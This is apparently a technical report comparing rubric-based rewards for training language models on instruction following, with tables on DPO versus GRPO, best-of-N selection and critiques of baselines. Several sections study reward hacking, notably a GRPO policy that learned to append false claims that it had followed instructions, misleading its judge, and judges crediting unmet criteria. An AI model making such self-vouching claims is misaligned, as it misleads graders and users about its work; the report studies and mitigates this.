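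Larger differences in accuracy do seem to matter. ReVeR is about 10 points more accurate than Rubric-ARM on instruction following, and its DPO policy scored 2.4 points higher on average. This comparison has only one training run per reward, and the two systems select their pairs differently, but the result fits the idea that accuracy on the relevant kind of pair is what matters.

### Testing a reward by selection

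A developer can test a reward without training anything by using it to select from a frozen model's responses, a method called best-of-$N$ selection. Liu and Wang sampled 16 responses to each IFEval and MulDimIF prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used each reward to select one, and scored the selected responses with the benchmarks' own code.

| How the response was picked | IFEval, mean | MulDimIF |
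|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.3 | 49.2 |
| Best competing reward | 81.4 | 55.2 |
| ReVeR | 85.1 | 60.3 |
| The benchmark's own code | 89.9 | 69.5 |

The last row shows the highest score any reward could reach with these responses. ReVeR achieved 67% of the possible gain on IFEval and 55% on MulDimIF, compared with 41% and 30% for the best competitor. It beat every competitor choosing from 16 responses even when it had only four to choose from. ReVeR got the same two scores before and after the reinforcement learning, which also suggests that the one-point rise in accuracy made little practical difference.

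Selection takes little compute because it can test every reward on the same responses. The two benchmarks have 1,741 prompts, so testing each reward takes about 28,000 gradings. Liu and Wang probably needed around 350,000 gradings to build one DPO dataset, before any training. With selection, a difference between two rewards also can't come from the learning rate, the loss or the number of rounds.

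Selecting the best of several responses is a useful test of a reward only if the responses vary in quality. Malik and colleagues sampled from a fairly weak model because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward hardly mattered. In their tests of 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with selection results overall (0.87), but less well on IFEval. A developer interested in instruction following should therefore run the selection test on instructions with constraints instead of inferring the result from a general benchmark.

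A reward that is good at selecting responses won't necessarily train a better model. In Malik and colleagues' table, the Llama-based reward was the best of the five at selection but nearly useless for PPO. Selection depends only on which response the reward ranks first, whereas DPO also learns from the rejected response. ReVeR also has an advantage specific to these two benchmarks, since its judge can run much the same checks as the code that scores them. Its lead could be smaller on requirements about tone or relevance, which no program can check.

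## The same rewards under offline and online training

In their policy experiment, Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice with each of four rubric rewards, once offline with DPO and once online with GRPO. The training instructions came from HIR-16K, an instruction-following dataset, and about 5,000 open-ended chat requests. Liu and Wang used each reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses per instruction for DPO, and to score groups of six responses for GRPO.

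The table shows each policy's average over IFEval, the 300-prompt IFBench, MulDimIF and Arena-Hard. The untrained policy averages 53.9.

| Reward | DPO | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 55.1 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 55.5 | 51.8 | −3.7 |
| ReVeR | 57.9 | 56.6 | −1.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 57.4 | 57.4 | 0.0 |

The gap between the best and worst reward is 2.8 points with DPO and 5.6 with GRPO. The gap is larger with GRPO because of the policy trained with Rubric-ARM, a reward that was mildly useful offline but harmful online. Without that policy, the gap is still 2.8 points with DPO but only 2.3 with GRPO, so online training didn't magnify the differences between rewards in general.

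The separate benchmarks show where the Rubric-ARM policy went wrong. Arena-Hard scores in brackets are adjusted for style.

| Training | IFEval, strict prompt-level | IFEval, loose prompt-level | IFBench | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 74.5 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 (53.1) |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 72.6 | 78.6 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.2 (52.5) |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 79.5 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 (53.4) |
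| DPO, ReVeR | 77.1 | 80.2 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.2 (54.8) |
| DPO, ReVeR after RL | 76.7 | 81.9 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.6 (54.0) |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 78.6 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 (54.0) |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 75.4 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 (55.6) |
| GRPO, ReVeR | 76.0 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 (52.5) |
| GRPO, ReVeR after RL | 76.0 | 79.1 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 (54.6) |

On the instruction-following benchmarks (strict IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF), online GRPO scored higher than offline DPO in three of twelve comparisons, lower in eight and the same in one. On unadjusted Arena-Hard, GRPO scored higher with three of the four rewards. Each policy comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point mean little.

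In ReVeR, DPO needed about 346,000 gradings from the judge, compared with about 130,000 for GRPO. DPO's practical advantage here is that the judge can do all the grading before training starts, and developers can reuse the scores.

### Policies that vouch for themselves

The Rubric-ARM policy trained with GRPO learned to output statements that it had followed the instructions. Liu and Wang counted both these statements and failures on MulDimIF's capitalisation constraints.

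| Training | IFEval responses ending in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | Of these, explicit claims of compliance | MulDimIF responses claiming compliance (of 1,200) | Capitalisation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 14 | 4% |
| DPO, ReVeR | 15 | 2 | 17 | 10% |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 17 | 1 | 47 | 34% |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 133 | 56 | 228 | 63% |
| GRPO, ReVeR | 15 | 2 | 20 | 7% |

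These additions can break the constraints they are meant to confirm. For example, a closing note in ordinary type violates an instruction to write the whole response in capitals. After training, the policy's strict IFEval score was almost 9 points lower, but its loose score, which ignores an opening or closing line, was slightly higher. The main part of each answer therefore followed the constraints about as well as before. Arena-Hard's judge rated the policy 9.1 points higher than before training, but only 2.5 points higher after adjusting for style.

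Liu and Wang point out that a judge without tools can check a claim of compliance only by reading the response. A program that counts words returns the same number whatever the response claims about itself. But Rubric-RM's judge has no tools either, and its GRPO policy made only one explicit claim of compliance on IFEval. Lacking tools therefore leaves a judge open to false claims, but the policy does not necessarily learn to make them.

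He, Li and colleagues (2026) saw the same behaviour in a much larger model. In *AdvancedIF*, they trained Llama 4 Maverick online with rubric rewards. In early experiments, the model added statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving high rewards. To stop this, they added two criteria to every rubric: the response must be free of odd artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They say this fixed the problem, but they support the claim with examples rather than counts.

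Liu and Wang give no counts for the Rubric-ARM policy trained with DPO. On IFEval, the gap between its loose and strict prompt-level scores is 2.4 points before training, 5.6 after DPO and 12.0 after GRPO. This suggests that DPO probably also taught the policy to add some unwanted text, but much less than GRPO did.

### A conflicting result for Rubric-ARM

Xu and colleagues found no such collapse in their own GRPO experiment with Rubric-ARM. They also trained the same starting model with one round of DPO and with several rounds of iterative DPO. AlpacaEval scores in brackets are adjusted for length.

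| Training with Rubric-ARM | IFEval, strict prompt-level | IFEval, loose prompt-level | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 75.0 | 28.2 | 33.5 (36.2) |
| DPO, one round | 76.0 | 78.7 | 35.0 | 47.1 (42.5) |
| Iterative DPO | 75.1 | 79.3 | 35.4 | 52.0 (44.0) |
| GRPO | 76.2 | 79.3 | 34.8 | 56.2 (44.8) |

Their GRPO policy scored 76.2% on strict IFEval, 12.8 points higher than the policy in Liu and Wang's experiment. Its loose score is only 3.1 points above its strict score, so there is little sign that it adds text that breaks constraints. It did learn to write longer responses, since its AlpacaEval gain shrinks from 22.7 points to 8.6 after adjusting for length.

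The reward should be the same in both experiments, because Liu and Wang say they used Rubric-ARM's original online reward. The judge compares each new response with the policy's greedy response, which the policy writes by always taking the most probable next word. The judge makes this comparison twice, swapping the order of the two responses, and the new response earns 1 for two wins, 0.5 for one and 0 for none.

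Liu and Wang's training settings would let their policy move further from its starting point than Xu and colleagues' settings would. Their learning rate was $1 \times 10^{-6}$, twice Xu and colleagues' $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and their penalty for moving away from the reference model had a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.001. Both weights are small compared with a reward that runs from 0 to 1, so the learning rate may matter more. The training prompts may also have mattered, because HIR-16K is full of explicit constraints, which give a policy many opportunities to earn reward by claiming to have met them.

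None of these explanations has been tested, and the difference could also be due to chance. A policy that happens to produce a few successful claims early could develop the habit, while another run with the same settings might not. Still, the two results show that Rubric-ARM can work well online but doesn't do so reliably.

Xu and colleagues' table also gives little reason to prefer online training for instruction following. One round of DPO achieved almost all of GRPO's gain on IFEval and a slightly larger gain on IFBench. GRPO's clearest advantage was on AlpacaEval, and most of that disappeared after adjusting for length.

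### Why fixed pairs limit exploitation

In DPO with a fixed dataset, the judge grades only responses that the policy generated before training, so a trick that is rare in those responses can affect few labels. Claims of compliance appeared in 1 of the untrained policy's 541 responses on IFEval and 14 of its 1,200 on MulDimIF. At those rates, about 320 to 2,000 of the roughly 173,000 responses sampled for DPO would contain such a claim. Even if the judge ranked all of these first, they would be the chosen response in at most 2% to 10% of ReVeR's 20,400 pairs. Training could still make such claims more common, but the judge wouldn't reward the new ones.

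GRPO has no such limit. Each training step in Liu and Wang's experiment uses 40 groups of six responses, one group per instruction. At the untrained policy's IFEval rate, an average of 0.4 of the 40 groups would contain at least one claim of compliance. At the trained Rubric-ARM policy's rate of 56 in 541, about 19 would. As more responses claim compliance, the judge can reward those claims more often, which makes them spread faster.

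Online training can reinforce good habits in the same way, but offline DPO cannot. Suppose a policy meets every constraint in a difficult instruction 5% of the time. Eight samples for DPO will include a complete success in about 34% of cases, and in the rest DPO can only compare failures. Six samples for GRPO are less likely to include one at first, at about 26%. But if training raises the policy's success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 74%, while the DPO data stay the same. Iterative DPO would refresh the data, but only between rounds.

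A model trained on fixed pairs can still learn a bias that affects ordinary responses, such as a preference for longer answers, because the initial samples include many long and short answers.

### How judging errors build up online

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a policy's reward without improving the quality the reward is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in online training on medical and science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same criteria.

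Their main measure covers criteria that the training judge has only just started to mark as met. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the judge credits criterion $k$ at the current checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge in medicine, so the problem isn't confined to small policies.

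The rate can rise even without hacking, because as real improvements become rarer, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of new credits. The scores are better evidence of hacking, since the weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

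The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, it credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general match in topic. The first kind of mistake is a clear risk for instruction following, where one criterion can easily combine several requirements, such as "ten one-sentence reviews".

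A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Rubrics for instruction following may be less skewed towards inclusion, because users often set limits on length or forbid particular words.

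Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to detect the peak without a stronger judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those responses are, per token, when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. In all four main runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run.

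### Changing the rubric during training

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence in Qwen3 models and tried to reduce it. GPT-4o mini provided the training reward, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded responses to separate test questions every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o mini for the same responses kept rising, to 72%.

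Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all the responses to a prompt against the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then gets no reward on the steps that omit that criterion. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria left out | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
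|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it, and it barely changes the best score. Stopping training at the right time would help more. In science, the ordinary policy scored 10 points higher at its peak than the 50% dropout policy did late in training. But a developer needs an independent measure to find that peak, while dropout is useful even without one.

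Dropping criteria independently works less well when several express the same requirement. If three do, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes it 50% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better late scores with blocks at every model size in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses led to a late medical score of 27.0%, which was worse than with ordinary training.

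These two studies used only online training, and neither tested instruction following. They support using a strong judge and checking progress with a different one, but they don't show how much hacking would occur with DPO.

### Online training in AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF is better evidence that online rubric rewards can work for instruction following when developers put enough effort into the judge. It introduces a benchmark and a training method, RIFL. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations with expert-written rubrics, and a response counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. The conversations cover complex single requests, instructions carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model.

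RIFL prepares the reward before it trains the policy:

1. Fine-tune a rubric generator on 20,000 to 30,000 prompts with human-written rubrics. This raised its F1 against held-out human rubrics from 0.64 to 0.79.
2. Fine-tune a judge on human gradings of about 5,000 prompts, then train it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000, rewarding agreement with human verdicts.
3. Freeze the judge and train the policy online on about 10,000 prompts. A response earns 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise.

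Training made the judge much more accurate. Its F1 for agreement with human graders rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on a strict measure that requires the right verdict on every criterion for a prompt. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.706. He and colleagues also report that the untrained judge was easier to exploit, though they don't measure by how much.

RIFL raised Llama 4 Maverick's average on AdvancedIF from 51.4% to 58.1%. The model also gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, and 4.0 on the original Arena-Hard. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. A different model, o3-mini, graded the AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge responses, so the gains are unlikely to come entirely from exploiting the training judge.

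He et al. compared the all-or-nothing reward with one that gives credit for each criterion met, and with an equal mix of the two. They report averages of 58.1% for all-or-nothing, 53.6% for partial credit and 55.7% for the mix. But the mix's three category scores (55.7, 53.3 and 49.5) average 52.8%, so someone probably copied the first score into the average column. The partial-credit results look odd too, with 49.8% on complex single requests, 11 points below the untrained model, and 64.4% on carried-over instructions, 13 points above it. Those two figures may be swapped, which wouldn't change the average. All-or-nothing scoring still leads by at least 4.5 points, though each reward was tested in only one run.

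## Separating the effect of the reward from the effect of the training procedure

A trained policy's score depends on the reward that labelled its data, on the training procedure, and on how well the two work together. Many papers report the score of a policy trained with a new reward and their own choice of procedure, then compare it with scores from earlier papers. Such a comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the reward.

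### A two-way design

A two-way design trains a policy with every combination of several rewards and several procedures. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score with reward $i$ and procedure $j$, $\bar S_{i\cdot}$ the average for reward $i$ over all procedures, $\bar S_{\cdot j}$ the average for procedure $j$ over all rewards, and $\bar S$ the average of all the scores. The effects are

$$\text{reward: } a_i = \bar S_{i\cdot} - \bar S, \qquad \text{procedure: } b_j = \bar S_{\cdot j} - \bar S, \qquad \text{interaction: } c_{ij} = S_{ij} - \bar S_{i\cdot} - \bar S_{\cdot j} + \bar S$$

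The interaction is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall average, the reward effect and the procedure effect. It is large when a reward works unusually well or badly with one procedure.

Liu and Wang ran a small experiment of this kind, training one policy with each combination of four rubric rewards and two procedures, DPO and GRPO. The eight policies average 55.85 over four benchmarks. The DPO policies average 0.63 points above that mean, and the GRPO policies 0.63 points below it.

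| Reward | Reward effect | Interaction with DPO | Interaction with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | −0.75 | −0.63 | +0.63 |
| Rubric-ARM | −2.20 | +1.23 | −1.23 |
| ReVeR | +1.40 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | +1.55 | −0.63 | +0.63 |

For example, the score for Rubric-ARM with GRPO is 55.85 − 2.20 − 0.63 − 1.23, or about 51.8. Measured by squared deviations from the average, the reward accounts for 72% of the variation among the eight scores, the procedure for 11% and the interaction for 17%. Without Rubric-ARM, the reward's share rises to 89%.

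These shares cover only the differences among the eight trained policies. On average, the policies score about 2 points higher than the untrained model, but the design can't isolate the cause of this shared gain. It might come from rubric rewards in general or from training on almost any labels. Separating the two would require training with a very different kind of reward or with random labels.

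Each combination also has only one training run, so the interaction can't be distinguished from chance. Much of the interaction comes from the collapse of the Rubric-ARM policy under GRPO, which Xu and colleagues did not see in their experiment. Liu and Wang evaluated each policy several times, but that reduces only the randomness in evaluation, not in training.

Chance differences in the test prompts are less of a concern. If two policies get different results on a share $d$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If $d$ is 15%, the 95% interval is ±3.3 points on IFEval's 541 prompts and ±1.7 points on the 2,041 prompts in IFEval, IFBench and MulDimIF combined. After DPO, ReVeR's policy passed about 77 more of those 2,041 prompts than Rubric-ARM's, a gap of 3.8 points, and Rubric-ARM's passed about 5 more than Rubric-RM's. So ReVeR's lead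 is probably real for these policies, but the gap between the two pairwise rewards, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Selection rules that differ between rewards

ReVeR's lead may still come partly from the way Liu and Wang selected pairs. ReVeR scored each of eight responses twice, and they kept a pair only if the score gap was large enough. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM can't score a single response, so Liu and Wang used a "bubble pass" of comparisons to find the best and worst. In a simple version, the current winner is compared with each remaining response in turn, so one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. If the judge is right in 75% of comparisons and the order is random, the best of eight responses is selected only about 34% of the time.

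The number of pairs may differ too. The paper reports 20,407 and 20,479 pairs for the two versions of ReVeR but gives no number for the pairwise rewards. The measured reward effect therefore includes some of what this report calls the training procedure. GRPO uses no pairs, so its results avoid this problem. ReVeR also beat Rubric-RM under GRPO, by 1.5 points before ReVeR's generator was trained with reinforcement learning and by 2.3 points after.

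The DPO and GRPO runs also differed in several settings. The DPO runs made about 320 updates with a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-7}$, and the GRPO runs made about 540 with $1 \times 10^{-6}$. DPO allowed sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, while GRPO capped responses at 2,048 tokens. The procedure effect of 0.63 points is therefore the difference between these two configurations, not between offline and online training in general.

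### Gains that another reward also produces

A simpler check is to keep the training procedure fixed, change the reward, and measure the gain. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO twice, once with Rubric-ARM and once with the reasoning judge RM-R1.

| Benchmark | Untrained | RM-R1 | Rubric-ARM | Share of Rubric-ARM's gain that RM-R1 achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, mean | 77.3 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 31% |
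| IFBench | 28.2 | 30.6 | 34.8 | 36% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 87% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 42.7 | 44.8 | 76% |

Using Rubric-ARM accounts for about two-thirds of the gain on the two instruction-following benchmarks, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval. This makes sense, because a reward that checks constraints one by one should help most where constraints determine the score.

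The shared gain isn't due only to the training procedure, because RM-R1 is a capable judge whose preferences will often match Rubric-ARM's. The shares also depend on the untrained model's scores, and the IFBench share is doubtful for reasons given below.

### Copied baselines and different settings

The published DPO comparisons are harder to interpret because Liu et al. and Xu et al. took most of their baseline scores from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, whose policies were trained quite differently.

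| Setting | Checklists | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs per update | 1,024 | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, falling to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Weight of the likelihood term | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Updates × learning rate, per 1,000 pairs | $4.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $12.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

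The last row is a rough guide to how far training can move the policy. AdamW, the optimiser that both rubric papers list, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the product in that row approximates the most that a weight can move. If the checklist runs used a similar optimiser, their larger batches almost exactly offset their tenfold higher learning rate. Rubric-ARM's settings allow 2.7 times as much movement per pair as Rubric-RM's. The guide does not account for the noisier updates that small batches give, which partly cancel each other out.

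The likelihood term is a more basic difference, because the Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM policies were trained with a different loss from the baselines. For the general and instruction-following benchmarks, neither paper retrains the Skywork, ArmoRM or holistic-judge policies with the new settings, although Liu and colleagues did train a policy on ArmoRM's labels for their medical experiment. It is therefore unclear how much of the newer rewards' lead those baselines would close with the same training.

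The copied scores also contain errors. Both papers repeat the checklist paper's incorrect mean IFEval score for Skywork, and both report the distilled policy's InFoBench score as 72.5 instead of the 73.5 in the original. These errors are too small to change any conclusion.

Differences in evaluation are more serious. Liu and colleagues rescored the untrained and checklist policies on InFoBench, which lowered both scores by 2 to 3 points, but left the other baselines as published. ArmoRM's published score of 83.5 is slightly above Rubric-RM's 83.0, but would be about 81 if rescoring lowered it by a similar amount.

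The style adjustment on Arena-Hard also seems to differ between papers. In the checklist paper, it lowers the scores of the untrained policy and all six policies trained from it, by 3.4 to 8.5 points. In the newer papers, it raises all five newly measured scores, by 0.1 to 3.5 points. Adjusted scores therefore shouldn't be compared across these papers. Rubric-RM beats checklists by 4.7 points on the adjusted score but trails by 1.7 on the raw score, and its adjusted lead may come entirely from the difference in adjustment.

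### More rounds with an older reward

Xu and colleagues also ran iterative DPO with three rewards, including the original checklists. Their results allow another comparison, both between rewards and between one round of DPO and several.

| Reward and rounds | IFEval, mean | InFoBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists, one | 78.6 | 81.5 | 28.2 | 54.6 | 37.1 | 50.5 |
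| Checklists, several | 79.5 | 81.8 | 32.0 | 51.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 |
| Rubric-RM, one | 79.5 | 83.0 | 30.3 | 52.9 | 41.3 | 53.6 |
| Rubric-RM, several | 79.4 | 83.3 | 33.7 | 56.3 | 42.0 | 54.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, one | 80.4 | 83.7 | 35.0 | 57.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| Rubric-ARM, several | 80.8 | 85.0 | 35.4 | 58.8 | 44.0 | 55.7 |

After one round of DPO, Rubric-RM scores 0.9 points higher than the checklist reward on IFEval and 2.1 points higher on IFBench. With more rounds, the checklist reward matches Rubric-RM's single-round score on IFEval and beats it on IFBench. On these two benchmarks, more rounds of DPO therefore improve scores at least as much as replacing the reward does.

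The rows with several rounds are the fairest comparison between the rewards, because the same researchers trained and evaluated all three policies, apparently with the same settings. Checklists and Rubric-RM are level on IFEval, but Rubric-RM leads by 1.5 points on InFoBench, 1.7 on IFBench, 2.8 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, 4.3 on WildBench and 5.2 on Arena-Hard. Rubric-ARM is ahead of both on every benchmark. So the newer rewards appear better, but Rubric-RM's advantage over checklists is mainly in general quality rather than following explicit constraints.

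Extra rounds add almost 4 points on IFBench for checklists, more than 3 for Rubric-RM and 0.4 for Rubric-ARM. Some of this variation is probably chance, and some may come from comparing policies that different groups trained. The one-round checklist policy is the original authors' model, so its gain also includes any effect of switching to new settings.

The table uses the rescored InFoBench figure for that model. With the published figure of 84.1, further rounds would seem to lower the score by 2.3 points instead of raising it by 0.3. Similarly, the checklist policy's Arena-Hard score falls by 3.5 points on the raw measure but rises by 6.2 on the adjusted one.

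Even a clean comparison of one round with several would mix three changes: more training, newer responses and an updated reference model. Chen and colleagues' self-labelled rounds, described at the start of this report, show that these changes can raise benchmark scores without any new outside feedback.

### Two identical IFBench scores

A score of 28.2 on IFBench appears for two different models. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the checklist policy and say they evaluated the official checkpoint. Xu and colleagues also give it as the checklist policy's score before further rounds, but their GRPO table lists it for untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

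The tie could be real, which would mean that one round of checklist DPO had no overall effect on unfamiliar constraints. If checklist training changed the result on 60 of the 300 prompts, with gains and losses equally likely, the chance of exactly 30 of each would be about 10%. Or someone could have copied the checklist policy's score into the row for the untrained model. The papers don't contain enough information to decide between the two explanations.

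Papers report different IFBench scores for Qwen2.5-7B even before further training. Liu and Wang got 33.7, while the CRPL experiments started from 26.5. Different sampling settings or a choice between strict and loose scoring may explain this gap of about 7 points. The gap is larger than Rubric-RM's reported lead over checklists on this benchmark, which is 2.1 points. IFBench scores are therefore worth comparing only within one paper, and preferably within one table.

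### Differences within the checklist experiment

Viswanathan and colleagues trained all their own baselines, which avoids most of these problems. But their rewards still differ in more than the labels.

For the scalar reward models and the checklist reward alike, 40% of the pairs were kept, but only the checklist reward's pairs were selected by the gap on a single criterion. If the gaps under two rewards were unrelated, only 40% of one reward's pairs would also be in the other's training set. The policies may therefore have been trained on quite different instructions.

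The checklist filter probably favours instructions with constraints that code can check. If a verifier program passes one response and fails the other, their scores on that criterion differ by 50 points even if the judge rates them equally. The checklist policy may therefore have seen more pairs about explicit constraints, which would help it on IFEval and FollowBench. Training every policy on the same pairs would show how much this matters.

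The checklist judge is also much larger than Skywork or ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on a larger model as a limitation, but note that checklists also beat the other methods that used the same model. The holistic judge is the best control for model size, although it produced only 25 scores per response. The checklist judge produced 25 per criterion, or 125 for a checklist with five criteria.

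Tuning was also slightly uneven. The learning rate fell to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ by the end of most runs, but to $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in the run with UltraFeedback ratings, because that made this baseline slightly stronger. This was fair to UltraFeedback, but the paper mentions no similar adjustment for Skywork, ArmoRM or the holistic judge.

### A cleaner test

In a cleaner test, researchers would use every reward to label the same stored instructions and response pairs, then train a policy on each set of labels with the same loss. Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment with nine reward models came close, but the reward models could still pick different responses from the same set.

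Rubric rewards would then need comparison with several simpler sources of labels:

| Labels | What a gain with these labels would reveal |
|---|---|
| Random | The effect of the instructions, the likelihood term and further training |
| Random, but matched to the rubric's preference for longer responses | The effect of length |
| A holistic judge with the same model and the same amount of grading | The effect of the judge's knowledge without a rubric |
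| Code like the benchmark's own | Roughly how much room there is for better labels |

Random labels give DPO nothing to learn about quality. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, and let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio gap between the better and worse responses. The expected loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

and it is lowest when

$$\beta\Delta = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

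With random labels, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the best gap is zero, so DPO doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction. The likelihood term would still train the policy to imitate a random selection of its own responses. If benchmark scores improve anyway, the labels can't be the cause.

Each reward also needs its own tuning, because the ideal value of $\beta\Delta$ depends on how many labels are wrong. By the formula, it is 0.85 when 30% are wrong and 2.20 when 10% are. More accurate labels therefore push the policy further, even with identical settings. If a researcher tries only one learning rate and one $\beta$, a reward may do better simply because those settings suit its error rate. Each reward should get the same number of trial runs, and the researchers should choose the settings on separate prompts that don't appear in the benchmarks. The calculation assumes that errors are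 random and that the policy doesn't memorise individual labels.

The length control should favour longer responses as often as the rubric does. If the rubric scores the longer response higher in 60% of pairs, the control should label the longer response as preferred in a random 60% of pairs. Any AlpacaEval gain from training on the control labels would then estimate how much of the rubric's gain comes from length.

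With random labels as a baseline, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{rubric}} - S_{\text{untrained}} = \big(S_{\text{rubric}} - S_{\text{random}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{untrained}}\big)$$

The first part is the effect of the labels and the second is the effect of everything else. Dividing the first by $S_{\text{code}} - S_{\text{random}}$ would give the fraction of the available improvement that the rubric achieves. Liu and Wang used the benchmarks' own code in this way to select responses, but not for training. In training, the code should check different types of constraint from those in at least one of the test sets, or the policy may learn only the benchmark's constraints.

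Labelling the same pairs with every reward leaves out any benefit a rubric might have in finding informative pairs. A second experiment could use each reward to select pairs from the same responses, with the number of pairs held equal. The difference between the two experiments' results would measure the effect of selection.

When two rewards mostly agree, training only on the pairs where they disagree gives an even sharper comparison. If they agree on 85% of 20,000 pairs, only the other 3,000 can produce a difference between the policies. Training one policy on those 3,000 pairs with the first reward's labels, and another with the second's, would compare opposite labels on identical text.

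Several training runs per reward, with different random seeds, would give a confidence interval for the difference in performance between rewards. Five seeds reduce the standard error from random variation in training by a factor of about 2.2 compared with one. The set of test prompts still needs to be large, because all five policies would be tested on the same prompts.

Comparing a rubric reward with the four controls takes a manageable amount of compute. In the checklist experiments, each policy took about 3 hours to train on eight H100 GPUs. With six tuning runs and five final runs each, the rubric reward and the controls would need 55 runs, or about 165 hours, which is less than twice the 92 hours that grading took. None of the four papers (on checklists, Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and ReVeR) includes a policy trained on random or length-only labels.

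### Controls in visual preference training

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested several parts of the procedure separately, for questions about images, in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses, sampling 32 per prompt. Each rubric separated essential criteria from additional ones. A judge graded each criterion three times, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 each time, and the median was used as the score. The chosen response had to get full credit on every essential criterion, except that one could get partial credit. The rejected response had to fall clearly short on the essential criteria.

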